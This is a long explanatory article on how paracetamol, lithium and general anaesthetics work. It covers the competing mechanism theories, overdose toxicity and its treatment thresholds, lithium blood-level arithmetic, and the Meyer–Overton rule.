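It is also unclear whether the body makes enough AM404 to matter, according to Jesus, Wirt and colleagues (2025) in *Acetaminophen attenuates pathological pain through a mechanism that requires CB1 cannabinoid receptors*. *AM404, paracetamol metabolite, prevents prostaglandin synthesis in activated microglia* reports that Högestätt's group measured 0.14, 1.6 and 10.3 picomoles of AM404 per gram of tissue 20 minutes after injections of 30, 100 and 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A picomole is a trillionth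 of a mole, and a gram of brain takes up about a millilitre, so the highest figure corresponds to roughly 10 nanomolar. AM404 is potent, so tiny amounts might be enough. For comparison with the injected doses, a 70-kilogram adult who takes 1 gram gets about 14 milligrams per kilogram, although small animals break drugs down faster and need more for the same effect.

### Sodium channels and the solved mystery

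In June 2025 Maatuf, Kushnir and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem placed paracetamol's site of action outside the brain (*The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally to directly inhibit sodium channels*). Nerve cells fire when sodium ions rush in through channels in their membranes, and two types of channel, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, are especially important in the cells that detect pain. The group showed that these cells make AM404 themselves. When they applied AM404 to sensory neurons from newborn rats, it blocked both channels at the site where local anaesthetics bind, and the cells stopped firing. Other breakdown products of paracetamol did not block the channels.

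The group also injected AM404 into the paws of live rats. The treated paw became less sensitive to heat and pressure, with the largest effect after about an hour, while the other paw responded as usual, according to Live Science's *We may finally know how Tylenol works*. This is good evidence for a local effect, since AM404 acting in the brain should have dulled both paws. NaV1.8 is also a plausible target in people, since suzetrigine, a drug that selectively blocks it, has relieved acute pain in clinical trials (Stewart, Osorno and colleagues, 2025, *Modulation of human dorsal root ganglion neuron firing*).

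Hebrew University announced in the headline of its press release, *Why Paracetamol Works* (2025), that the discovery "Ends Longstanding Mystery". The paper makes a narrower but still bold claim, that AM404's action on these channels is the main source of the pain relief. Alexander Binshtok, one of the study's leaders, was more careful in an interview, *Hebrew University Study Sheds Light on How Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Works*, saying that the action outside the brain "appears to significantly contribute". Nial Wheate, a pharmaceutical chemist who took no part in the work, told Live Science that results in rats may not hold in humans.

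Injecting AM404 into a paw shows what it can do at the injected concentration, but it also leaves open how much AM404 nerve endings make after someone swallows a tablet. In the same laboratory's next study, *The psychoactive cannabinoid THC inhibits peripheral nociceptors by targeting NaV1.7 and NaV1.8*, Maatuf, Iskimov and colleagues (2026) found that THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, blocks the same two channels at the same site. They cite earlier work in which two other cannabis compounds also inhibited sodium channels in pain-sensing cells. If several such molecules can do this in a dish, the effect is less distinctive, and the case for AM404 depends more on showing that people produce enough of it. The THC study did not repeat the AM404 experiments, and confirmation from an independent laboratory would be more convincing.

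Other groups' results are hard to reconcile with a mainly local action. Jesus and colleagues gave paracetamol to mice with an inflamed or surgically cut paw. Drugs that block CB1 throughout the body suppressed the pain relief, but in the inflamed mice a CB1 blocker that hardly enters the brain made no difference. If paracetamol worked mainly by silencing nerve endings, blocking a receptor in the brain should not have mattered so much. Their work is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

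The same experiments conflict with another study from May 2025. Jesus and colleagues found that inhibitors of DAGL, the enzyme that makes the brain's own cannabinoid, weakened paracetamol's pain relief, and concluded that the drug depends on the enzyme. Dvorakova, Bosquez-Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Acetaminophen inhibits diacylglycerol lipase synthesis of 2-arachidonoyl glycerol*, concluded almost the reverse, that paracetamol works by inhibiting one form of DAGL. RHC-80267, one of the inhibitors that weakened paracetamol in the first study, relieved pain by itself in the second. Dvorakova and colleagues used a different test, measuring how mice respond to a hot plate. The enzyme may play different roles in different kinds of pain, but the two accounts cannot both be the general explanation.

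A group in Vienna also places the action outside the brain but proposes a different target. Ray, Salzer and colleagues found that NAPQI, the by-product responsible for liver damage, quiets pain neurons by opening Kv7 potassium channels (*The paracetamol metabolite N-acetylp-benzoquinone imine reduces excitability in first- and second-order neurons*, 2019). Stampf, Ciotu and colleagues then tested this in live animals with inflammation (*Analgesic Action of Acetaminophen via Kv7 Channels*, 2022). A Kv7 blocker reduced paracetamol's effect when the blocker circulated through the body, but not when the researchers injected it around the spinal cord.

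The older account also still has support. *A non-toxic analgesic elicits cell-specific genomic and epigenomic modulation*, published in July 2025, compares paracetamol with an experimental relative, SRP-001, and treats TRPV1 in the midbrain as essential to the pain relief. It also reports that both drugs reduce FAAH, which complicates the AM404 account because FAAH is the enzyme that makes AM404. Fifteen months after the sodium-channel paper, Nicolas and colleagues still describe the mechanism as incompletely defined, with no single target confirmed in humans.

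### Where the drug relieves pain

Doctors can prescribe the drug without choosing between these theories because trials have shown what a standard dose does in some common situations. In a Cochrane review of single doses after surgery, Toms and colleagues (2008) found that about half the patients who took paracetamol had their pain at least halved over four to six hours, compared with about a fifth of those who took a placebo. According to *An Updated Review*, a single dose of 1 gram relieves more pain than one of 500 or 650 milligrams, and side effects are rare in healthy adults who take no more than 4 grams a day.

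These predictions failed when doctors extended them to low back pain and osteoarthritis. In 2014 the PACE trial randomly assigned about 1,650 people with new low back pain to paracetamol or a placebo. The median recovery time was 17 days with paracetamol and 16 days with the placebo. Machado and colleagues later pooled the trials and found a difference of about half a point on a 100-point scale for back pain, and a benefit too small to matter to most patients with osteoarthritis. Nicolas and colleagues trace the mistake to guidelines that relied on habit and on results from other kinds of pain. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended paracetamol as the first drug for low back pain in 2009 and now advises against using it alone. Prescribing has changed much less than the guidelines.

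Placebo-controlled trials changed the advice on paracetamol for inflamed joints. An agreed explanation of how the drug works might have raised doubts sooner, but doctors already knew that it does little against inflammation, which made it an odd choice for an inflamed joint.

### How an overdose destroys the liver

Nobody had foreseen paracetamol's worst harm, which was liver damage from overdoses. In 1966, ten years after Panadol went on sale in Britain, Davidson and Eastham described two patients who had died of liver failure after overdosing. Someone who has taken a dangerous amount may feel only slightly unwell on the first day, and the liver damage usually peaks on the third or fourth.

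In 1973, a group at the US National Institutes of Health that included Jerry Mitchell, David Jollow and, once again, Bernard Brodie explained how paracetamol damages the liver. When they gave mice a drug that increased the activity of liver enzymes known as cytochrome P450, paracetamol killed more liver cells, and when they inhibited the enzymes, it killed fewer. This suggested that the poison was something the enzymes made from paracetamol. They then used radioactive paracetamol to trace it, and found that some of the radioactive material had bonded permanently to liver proteins, mostly in the areas where cells died.

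Glutathione, a small molecule that liver cells use to neutralise reactive chemicals, completed the explanation. Very little paracetamol bonded to proteins until the mice had used up about 70 per cent of their glutathione, after which both the bonding and the cell death rose steeply. Lowering glutathione beforehand made the drug more toxic, while giving cysteine, an ingredient of glutathione, protected the animals. Chemists later confirmed that the reactive by-product was NAPQI.

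At an ordinary dose, the liver attaches harmless chemical groups to most of the paracetamol, and the kidneys remove the result. P450 enzymes turn perhaps 5 to 10 per cent into toxic NAPQI, which glutathione neutralises. An overdose overwhelms the harmless routes, so the liver makes more NAPQI and eventually runs out of glutathione. This explains why the danger rises so sharply beyond a certain dose, and it helps identify people who need a lower limit. According to *An Updated Review*, malnutrition and alcoholism can leave a person with less glutathione or more active P450 enzymes, so even usual doses may do harm.

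Both this work and the research on AM404 involved altering enzymes in mice, but only the 1973 account led to a treatment that worked in people. Glutathione does not enter liver cells easily, so doctors looked for something the cells could turn into it. Laurie Prescott's group in Edinburgh first tried cysteamine, which had unpleasant side effects, and then acetylcysteine. In 1979 they reported severe liver damage in 1 of 62 severely poisoned patients given acetylcysteine within ten hours, compared with 33 of 57 earlier patients given only supportive care. The groups were not randomised, but the gap between 2 per cent and 58 per cent is too large for ordinary differences between patients to explain.

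### The treatment line

Acetylcysteine works best within about eight hours of the overdose, when blood tests of the liver are often still normal. Doctors therefore need to decide whom to treat before they can see any damage. In 1975 Barry Rumack and Henry Matthew published a graph, now called the Rumack–Matthew nomogram, that plots the level of paracetamol in the blood against the hours since the overdose. A line on the graph separates patients who need treatment from those who probably do not.

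The line they derived from earlier patients started at 200 micrograms per millilitre at four hours. American doctors adopted one that was 25 per cent lower, to leave a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level at which they act and the level at which they expect harm. This line starts at 150 and halves every four hours:

C(t) = 150 × 2^(−(t − 4)/4)

Here t is the number of hours since the overdose and C is the blood level in micrograms per millilitre. Since 2012, Britain has used a line that starts at 100 and falls at the same rate.

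| Hours since overdose | US line | UK line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 100 |
| 8 | 75 | 50 |
| 12 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 16 | 18.75 | 12.5 |

Suppose a blood test shows 90 micrograms of paracetamol per millilitre. Eight hours after the overdose, that is above both the American and British lines, and the patient needs acetylcysteine. At six hours, the American line is at 150 × 2^(−0.5), or about 106, and the British line is at about 71, so a British doctor following the graph would treat the patient but an American doctor would not. The lower line protects a few more people, but Bateman and colleagues (2014) estimated that the British change cost about £17 million for each death it prevented. Acetylcysteine can also cause reactions that resemble an allergy.

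The formula is an empirical law based on the blood levels and outcomes of past patients, and it does not refer to NAPQI or glutathione. It has been tested only for a single overdose taken at a known time, at least four hours earlier, so that the drug has had time to reach the blood. If someone has taken too many tablets over two days, the formula still gives an answer, but it may be dangerously reassuring. In such cases guidelines base decisions on the patient's history and liver tests, and often advise treatment without waiting for the graph.

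### Smaller packs

An antidote cannot help people who reach hospital too late. Paracetamol still causes around 500 deaths a year in the United States, according to Dvorakova and colleagues. In September 1998, the British government restricted packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. It hoped to limit the number of tablets people had at home, because many overdoses are impulsive.

Deaths fell, but researchers disagreed about why. Morgan and colleagues (2007) compared paracetamol with other methods of suicide in England and Wales and found that deaths from other drugs and from non-drug poisoning had fallen at about the same time, so the smaller packs might have coincided with a general decline. Hawton and colleagues (2013) used a longer run of data, up to 2009, and estimated 43 per cent fewer deaths than the earlier trend predicted, or 765 fewer over about 11 years. Their result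 changed little when they allowed for the decline in other suicides. Registrations for a liver transplant after paracetamol poisoning also fell, by 61 per cent, though the number of transplants did not fall significantly.

The later study makes it likely that the packs saved lives. The number of lives saved is less certain, because it depends on guessing how many people would have died if the old trend had continued. US regulators focused on accidental overdoses and limited prescription painkillers that combine paracetamol with another drug to 325 milligrams of paracetamol per tablet. Orandi and colleagues (2023) found that hospital admissions for poisoning with paracetamol–opioid combinations declined after regulators announced the limit.

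### Autism and use in pregnancy

A harm that might appear slowly, or only in some people, is harder to detect. Nicolas and colleagues describe observational studies in which people who took more paracetamol over long periods had more heart, kidney and stomach problems. However, people in poor health have more pain and take more painkillers, so the drug may not be responsible. The same difficulty is central to a dispute over its use in pregnancy.

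Several studies had found that children whose mothers took paracetamol while pregnant were somewhat more likely to be diagnosed with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In August 2025, Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of neurodevelopmental disorders and concluded that the evidence was consistent with a link. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the process of changing the drug's label. A campaign group also petitioned the agency for stronger warnings. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, replied that the evidence does not support a causal link and that the FDA had repeatedly reached the same view, as recently as August. Kenvue has an obvious interest in the answer, but outside researchers had already tested the link independently.

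Women take paracetamol in pregnancy for conditions such as fever, infection or migraine, which might themselves affect the child. Genes that make autism or ADHD more likely may also be more common among people who have more pain. Researchers can adjust for factors they have recorded, but not for unmeasured genes or habits. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem because they share many genes and usually a home. If the drug is harmful, a difference should remain between siblings whose mother took it in one pregnancy but not the other.

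Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) did both kinds of analysis with Swedish records of nearly 2.5 million children. By age 10, 1.53 per cent of exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33 per cent of unexposed children. After ordinary adjustments, exposed children were diagnosed at 1.05 times the rate of unexposed children, a small but statistically clear difference. Between siblings, the ratio was 0.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. For ADHD, the ratio fell from 1.07 to 0.98 in the sibling comparison.

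Critics of the sibling study point out that only 7.5 per cent of the Swedish mothers had a record of taking paracetamol, whereas about half of pregnant women report using it in surveys elsewhere. Many children in the unexposed group must therefore have been exposed, which would hide part of any real effect. Such errors weaken comparisons between siblings more than comparisons between unrelated children, so the Swedish result cannot exclude a very small risk. But a Japanese study of more than 200,000 children, using different records, also found no clear link once it compared siblings.

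More recent reviews have mostly supported the sibling studies. Nicolas and colleagues cite a 2025 umbrella review (a review of systematic reviews) that found no clear evidence of a link with autism or ADHD and attributed the earlier associations largely to family factors. D'Antonio and colleagues (2026) pooled the sibling comparisons and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.03). A doctor advising a pregnant woman with a high fever must also consider that the fever can harm the baby and that ibuprofen and similar drugs are unsafe late in pregnancy.

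## Lithium for bipolar disorder

Doctors treat bipolar disorder with salts of the metal lithium. People with the illness have episodes of mania, in which they may be elated or irritable, hardly sleep and act recklessly. Most also have episodes of depression. Lithium calms mania and makes new episodes less frequent, but nobody has established how. Its *therapeutic index*, the ratio of the harmful blood level to the effective one, is small, so people need regular blood tests for as long as they take it.

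### Guinea pigs and uric acid

In the nineteenth century, doctors noticed that lithium dissolves uric acid, which forms crystals in the joints of people with gout. Many also blamed uric acid for other illnesses, including mania and depression, and in 1886 the Danish physician Carl Lange recommended lithium for recurrent depression. But a dose large enough to dissolve the crystals in the body would be poisonous, as Fountoulakis (2025) recounts in *The Rise of a Legend*, and psychiatrists gave up both lithium and the uric acid theory.

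John Cade, a psychiatrist near Melbourne, returned to lithium in the late 1940s. He suspected that mania came from an excess of some normal body substance, much as an overactive thyroid produces too much hormone, so he looked for the excess in urine. Working in a disused hospital kitchen, he injected urine into guinea pigs and concluded, wrongly, that urine from manic patients was especially deadly. Urea, the main waste product in urine, killed the animals in the same way, but manic patients did not have more of it than other people, so Cade wondered whether uric acid made urea more toxic. Because uric acid barely dissolves in water, he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate.

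The mixture was less toxic than Cade expected. He then tried lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid. According to Schioldann's *Cade's choice of lithium*, urea killed five of ten guinea pigs when given alone, but none of ten when Cade added lithium. Large doses of lithium carbonate by itself left the animals awake but very lethargic for an hour or two, which gave him the idea of trying it in mania.

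The lethargy was probably an early sign of poisoning, since later researchers reproduced it only with toxic doses. Belmaker (2025) points out in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that the injections also cause painful abdominal ulcers, which would discourage an animal from moving. He calls the discovery a "comedy of errors". Like Meduna's theory of epilepsy and schizophrenia, Cade's mistaken reasoning led to a treatment that worked.

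### The first patient and the salt substitutes

Cade took lithium himself, noticed no ill effects, and began treating patients in March 1948. His 1949 paper, which Schioldann describes in *Cade's clinical trial of lithium*, covered ten people with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with depression. All ten manic patients improved within a couple of weeks, and those who stopped taking lithium relapsed. Three of the patients with schizophrenia became calmer but did not otherwise recover, and the depressed patients did not change. Cade had no control group, but the relapses were good evidence that lithium had caused the improvement.

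Cade's first lithium patient, a man of about 50 known as W.B., had been manic for five years. ECT had helped him in 1946, but only for a few months. On lithium he recovered, went home and returned to his old job. He then stopped taking it, relapsed, and recovered again when Cade restarted it. Schioldann reports in *Cade's first lithium patient, W.B* that by early 1950 W.B. was vomiting and had a slow heartbeat. Cade stopped the lithium in March, writing that W.B. would be better off as a "care-free restless case of mania". The mania returned so severely that in May Cade judged it as dangerous as the drug and restarted treatment. W.B. became semi-conscious, had three seizures and died on 23 May. Cade recorded lithium poisoning as a cause of death but never published this, and he gave up using lithium.

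Americans had already died from a different lithium product. In 1948, companies began selling lithium chloride as a salt substitute for people with heart disease or high blood pressure. In February 1949, Time magazine reported two deaths and five other cases of illness at a Cleveland clinic, along with a warning from the FDA: "Stop using this dangerous poison at once." A medical journal reported a third death in March, according to Schioldann's *The lithium toxicity scare*. The FDA banned lithium until 1970.

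These customers were at particular risk because they were on low-salt diets. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, and they retain more of both when the body is short of sodium. The customers were therefore likely to accumulate lithium, and nobody was measuring the level in their blood.

### Measuring lithium in blood

Charles Noack and Edward Trautner, also in Melbourne, were the first to measure blood lithium levels while treating mania. They used a flame photometer, which heats a sample in a flame and measures the red light that lithium emits. The brighter the light, the more lithium the sample contains. Noack and Trautner started with Cade's doses, and reduced or stopped them when patients showed signs of poisoning. None of their 100 patients died or became seriously poisoned, and all but one of the more than 30 with mania improved. The average blood level was about 1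 millimole per litre (mmol/l).

This made the blood level a *warning measurement*, a quantity that doctors can check during treatment and that changes before serious harm occurs. It is imperfect, since one of Noack and Trautner's patients reached 2.1 mmol/l without any sign of poisoning. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* gives a target of 0.8 to 1.2 for acute mania and describes levels of 1.5 or more as toxic, but cautions that some people, especially older ones, show signs of poisoning within the target range, so doctors must also examine the patient. The margin between target and toxic levels matters all the more because lithium, unlike paracetamol, has no specific antidote.

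### Calculating the level

The body does not break lithium down. The kidneys excrete it unchanged, at a rate proportional to its level in the blood, according to *Lithium Augmentation in Treatment‐Resistant Depression*. The volume of blood they clear of lithium in a given time is the patient's *clearance*. When someone has taken the same dose for long enough, as much lithium leaves the body each day as enters it, so

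average level = daily intake ÷ daily clearance

A patient who takes 900 mg of lithium carbonate a day gets about 24 mmol of lithium, since one mole of the compound weighs 73.89 grams and contains two moles of lithium. If the patient's kidneys clear 25 ml a minute, or 36 litres a day, the average level is 24 ÷ 36, or about 0.7 mmol/l. If they clear only half as much, the level doubles to about 1.4, which is above the usual range for long-term treatment of 0.6 to 1.2 given in an older US label reproduced by Medthority.

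A clearance of 25 ml a minute is high. *Population Pharmacokinetics and Dosing Regimen of Lithium in Chinese Patients* gives a typical figure equivalent to about 15, and cites earlier estimates from 8.5 to 24.5. The same 900 mg therefore leads to very different levels:

| Clearance (ml a minute) | Clearance (litres a day) | Average level (mmol/l) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 22 | 1.1 |
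| 12.5 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 8.5 | 12 | 2.0 |

Clearance can also change quickly in one person. Healthy kidneys filter about 120 ml of fluid a minute and then reabsorb around 80 per cent of the lithium in it, alongside sodium, as *Lithium in borderline personality disorder* explains. This leaves a clearance of about 24 ml a minute. If dehydration or loss of salt raises the reabsorbed share to 90 per cent, clearance falls to 12 ml a minute and the blood level of lithium eventually doubles on the same dose.

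The rise takes several days. The body normally clears half of its lithium in about a day, but this takes two days if clearance halves. The level in the example would then pass 1.0 after about two days and reach nearly 1.2 after four. A blood test then would reveal the problem, but a stable patient may go months between routine tests. The FDA therefore advises extra tests when a patient falls ill or starts certain other drugs, including painkillers such as ibuprofen and some drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors take the sample 12 hours after the last dose so that they can compare one test with the next.

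A similar calculation can help a doctor choose the first dose. Kavanagh, Asprey and colleagues (2025), in *A one-compartment model provides benchmark Lithium dose prediction*, treated the body as a single volume of water and estimated that volume from age, sex, height and weight. In 54 patients already on a stable dose, the predicted dose was on average 10 mg too high, although errors in individuals were commonly around 150 mg. The researchers had excluded five patients with very large errors, some of whom may not have taken their tablets as prescribed. When the model predicted a level outside the desired range, it was right about one time in eight, so it cannot replace blood tests.

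This arithmetic requires no theory of mood, but it does require knowing how the kidneys remove lithium and, from trials and experience, which blood levels help.

### The "therapeutic myth"

The Danish physician Mogens Schou followed up the Australian work with one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry. In *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts* (1954), he and his colleagues assigned manic patients to lithium or a placebo by tossing a coin, and alternated the two every two weeks. The results confirmed that lithium relieved mania, and Schou thought it did more than sedate patients.

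It was harder to establish whether lithium could also prevent future episodes. In 1967 Schou and Poul Baastrup compared patients' histories before and during long-term treatment. Relapses came every 8 months on average before lithium and every 60 to 85 months on it. But people tend to start a treatment when their illness has been unusually bad, and some would have improved anyway. In 1968 Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd asked in *The Lancet* whether preventive lithium was "another therapeutic myth". Some critics also called Schou biased because he had treated his own brother successfully. Fountoulakis admires Schou but concedes that the critics were probably right about his methods.

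Baastrup, Schou and their colleagues answered them in 1970 with a double-blind trial in 84 patients who had been taking lithium for at least a year. They secretly switched 39 to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 who stayed on lithium. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the trial included only people who were already doing well on the drug. Researchers later found that stopping lithium suddenly can provoke mania, which may have added to the relapses in the placebo group.

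Later trials found a smaller benefit. Geddes and colleagues (2004) pooled five trials with 770 patients, in which about 40 per cent of people on lithium relapsed, compared with 60 per cent on a placebo. Lithium clearly protected against mania, but its effect on depression was uncertain. In BALANCE, a trial that compared lithium with the epilepsy drug valproate, 41 per cent of patients on lithium and 31 per cent on valproate remained free of episodes. Belmaker considers this difference too small to be decisive, and cites a 12-month trial in which lithium did no better than a placebo on most measures. He still prescribes lithium, but as one of several effective treatments. Kavanagh and colleagues think that, of all the drugs for bipolar disorder, lithium has the best evidence for prevention.

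The evidence on suicide is less settled. Cipriani and colleagues (2013) pooled randomised trials and found 87 per cent lower odds of suicide with lithium than with a placebo, but so few people had died that the confidence interval ran from 34 to 97 per cent. Nabi and colleagues (2022) included only trials published since 2000, some of which had no suicides, and found no significant difference. Katz and colleagues (2022) tested lithium in 519 US veterans with bipolar disorder or depression who had recently survived a suicidal crisis. Further suicidal events occurred in 65 people on lithium and 62 on a placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early because lithium was not reducing them. The average lithium level at three months was only about 0.5 mmol/l, so the trial provides little evidence about higher levels.

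Many observational studies also find fewer suicides among people on lithium. Belmaker suggests that this may result from extra contact with doctors during blood monitoring, since clozapine, the other drug linked to fewer suicides, also requires frequent blood tests. That could not explain a difference in placebo-controlled trials, where both groups have the same tests, but those trials had very few deaths.

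### Too many possible mechanisms

The inositol depletion theory concerns signalling inside nerve cells. When certain receptors are active, the cell splits a membrane fat to make a chemical messenger, then recycles the messenger to recover inositol, which it needs for more signals. In 1980 Loretta Hallcher and William Sherman showed that lithium inhibits an enzyme in this recycling. Michael Berridge proposed in 1989 that lithium therefore weakens signalling by depleting the cell's inositol.

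The theory also offered a reason why lithium might affect overactive cells most. The enzyme's speed v depends on the amount of material S waiting to be recycled:

v = Vmax × S ÷ (Km + S × (1 + L/K))

Here L is the lithium level, K is about 0.8 mmol/l, and Vmax and Km are constants for the enzyme. Lithium makes little difference when S is small, as in a quiet cell, but a lithium level of 0.8 mmol/l cuts the enzyme's speed almost in half when S is large. Ordinary treatment produces about this level in the blood, although the level inside a brain cell may differ.

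Some animal experiments supported the theory. Giving rodents inositol reversed some of lithium's effects on behaviour, and mice without the gene for the enzyme behaved as if they had received lithium. But in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that ebselen, another drug that inhibits the enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, did not reproduce lithium's effects in important tests. Inositol also failed as an antidote to lithium poisoning, but this is weaker evidence against the theory because lithium might poison people through a different mechanism from the one that stabilises their mood.

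A second theory is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme that regulates more than a hundred other proteins. Two groups showed in 1996 that lithium inhibits it directly, and researchers later found the same effect with valproate, which suggested that drugs for bipolar disorder might share a mechanism. However, Belmaker puts the concentration needed for the direct effect at about 2.1 mmol/l, which would be toxic in blood. Lithium also inhibits GSK-3 indirectly, so this does not refute the theory. A better test would be to give patients a drug that inhibits GSK-3 in the brain and does little else, but nobody has developed a suitable one.

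Researchers have also proposed that lithium works by reducing cyclic AMP (another messenger inside cells), increasing a protein that helps neurons survive, or altering serotonin or dopamine. Belmaker observes that in each period researchers found lithium acting on whichever system was fashionable at the time. One reason may be that lithium circulates at about a million times the nanomolar concentrations at which many drugs bind to their targets, so it can affect many processes at once.

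*The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (2025) is more hopeful, because many newer findings are linked to GSK-3 and the inositol system. But a change in either system may be a side effect of treatment, and other drugs control bipolar disorder but share no known mechanism with lithium. The diagnosis may also cover several illnesses, in which case a single explanation might not exist.

### Finding out who responds

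Doctors have no laboratory test that predicts who will benefit from lithium. Someone whose episodes come every eight months, the average before treatment in the 1967 study, may need more than a year on lithium before anyone can tell whether it is working. If it fails, the patient will have had side effects and further episodes during that time before trying another treatment.

Genetic studies have not made it possible to predict who will respond to lithium. An international group searched the genomes of 2,563 patients and found one region associated with response, which Belmaker thinks is unlikely to explain much of the variation. The best clinical clue is a pattern of complete recovery between episodes with few other psychiatric problems. But patients with this pattern might do well on any drug, and few studies have checked whether they respond better to lithium than to other drugs.

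Neurons grown from patients' cells are a more promising lead. In experiments described in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, neurons from people with bipolar disorder were overactive, and lithium reduced the activity only in neurons from people who had responded to the drug. Researchers would still have to show that these neurons can predict new patients' responses before treatment. If they succeeded, doctors could have a useful test before anyone knows how lithium works.

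### Kidneys, thyroid and falling use

Keeping the blood level in range prevents most acute poisoning but not all long-term harm. Lithium can make the kidneys less able to concentrate urine, which leaves patients thirsty and at risk of dehydration. Over many years it can also scar the kidneys. McKnight and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of lithium's side effects and found that about 0.5 per cent of patients had needed dialysis or a kidney transplant. Clinical hypothyroidism, in which the thyroid makes too little hormone, was nearly six times as likely with lithium as with a placebo. Lithium can also overstimulate the parathyroid glands, which raises calcium in the blood.

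The lithium level does not reveal any of these problems by itself, so doctors also check the kidneys and thyroid before treatment and regularly afterwards, and monitor calcium during long-term use. Hormone tablets can usually correct an underactive thyroid while the patient stays on lithium. Kidney damage is harder to manage because it may not fully reverse, and because damaged kidneys clear lithium more slowly, so a dose that was once safe can become toxic. Kavanagh and colleagues cite research linking even a single level above 1.0 mmol/l to a lasting decline in kidney function, and many doctors now aim for 0.6 to 0.8. Going lower to protect the kidneys would increase the risk of relapse.

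Belmaker reports that lithium use has declined in every major country where it was once common. In the United States, the share of psychiatrist visits for bipolar disorder involving lithium or an antiepileptic mood stabiliser fell from 62 per cent in 1997–2000 to 26 per cent in 2013–2016, while the share involving a newer antipsychotic rose from 12 to 51 per cent (Rhee and colleagues, 2020). Kavanagh and colleagues attribute lithium's decline partly to fear of its side effects and partly to the blood tests it requires. Companies also have little reason to promote a drug they cannot patent. The newer antipsychotics are more convenient, but Belmaker blames them for widespread obesity and diabetes among patients.

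## General anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient is unconscious, forms no memories and does not move when a surgeon cuts. According to *Windows to Consciousness*, a recent review, more than 300 million people receive it each year. Researchers know many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but not how the drugs remove consciousness. As with paracetamol, they understand the main danger better than the benefit. Anaesthetics weaken breathing and circulation at doses not far above the useful ones, and a few minutes without enough oxygen can kill a patient or damage the brain.

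### From ether to xenon

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon operated on a tumour in the man's neck. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had used ether for surgery in 1842 but had not published his results. After Morton's demonstration, the practice spread to Europe within months, although nobody knew how ether worked.

Doctors have since found many other anaesthetics, which have little in common chemically. Ether is a short chain of carbon atoms with an oxygen atom in the middle, and nitrous oxide has only three atoms. Propofol, which anaesthetists inject at the start of most operations, is built around a ring of carbon atoms. Xenon is an element whose atoms hardly ever bond with anything.

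Xenon is an especially puzzling anaesthetic. At a high enough concentration it makes people unconscious, and they breathe it out unchanged. Most drugs work because their shape and electrical charges fit a particular site on a protein, but a xenon atom is an uncharged sphere and can act only through the weak attractions that exist between any neighbouring atoms.

### The Meyer–Overton rule

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that, across these dissimilar substances, the more readily one dissolved in olive oil, the less of it they needed to anaesthetise a tadpole. This became known as the Meyer–Overton rule.

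To test the rule on inhaled anaesthetics, researchers use a standard measure of strength called the *minimum alveolar concentration*, or MAC. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* defines it as the concentration that prevents movement in half of subjects after a specified painful stimulus. For patients, the stimulus is usually a surgeon's first cut. "Alveolar" refers to the air sacs of the lungs. After some minutes of steady breathing, the pressure of the gas there is about the same as in the brain, so anaesthetists can estimate the brain's exposure from the patient's breath.

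If the rule holds, a weak anaesthetic, which has a high MAC, should dissolve poorly in oil, and MAC multiplied by oil solubility should be roughly the same for every agent. The table uses typical textbook values, which differ a little between sources. The solubility is the *oil/gas partition coefficient*, the concentration of the agent in oil divided by its concentration in the gas above the oil.

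| Agent | MAC (% of one atmosphere) | Oil/gas solubility | MAC × solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.46 |
| Xenon | 71 | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| Isoflurane | 1.15 | 91 | 1.05 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.68 |
| Methoxyflurane | 0.16 | 970 | 1.55 |

For isoflurane, the product is 0.0115 × 91, or about 1.05. MAC varies 650-fold between these agents, but the largest product is only 1.6 times the smallest. The product is the number of litres of the gas that would dissolve in a litre of oil at the concentration where half of patients keep still. The rule therefore implies that anaesthesia begins when an oily part of the body has taken up a certain amount of anaesthetic, whatever the anaesthetic is.

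This lets the rule predict the potency of anaesthetics that are not in the table. Ether has an oil/gas solubility of about 65, so dividing the average product, 1.4, by 65 predicts a MAC of 2.2 per cent. The measured value is about 1.9. *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics* cites an experiment that found a correlation of 0.997 between potency and solubility, and notes that the potencies of inhaled anaesthetics vary more than 100,000-fold.

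Anaesthetists rely on the measured MAC of each drug and on how it varies. About 1.3 times MAC keeps around 95 per cent of patients still. MAC falls by roughly 6 per cent for each decade of adult life, so an 80-year-old needs about a fifth less than a 40-year-old. The effects of two gases roughly add up, so half the MAC of nitrous oxide plus half the MAC of isoflurane works about as well as a full MAC of either. This lets anaesthetists use nitrous oxide, which is too weak to be reliable by itself at normal pressure because its MAC is above 100 per cent. According to *General Anesthetics*, an agent that dissolves more readily in blood takes effect and wears off more slowly.

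### Movement and awareness

MAC is defined by movement, not consciousness. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that the animals' MAC hardly changed. Anaesthetics must therefore prevent movement largely by acting below the forebrain, mainly in the spinal cord. People usually lose consciousness at a lower concentration, about a third of MAC for isoflurane but closer to two-thirds for nitrous oxide.

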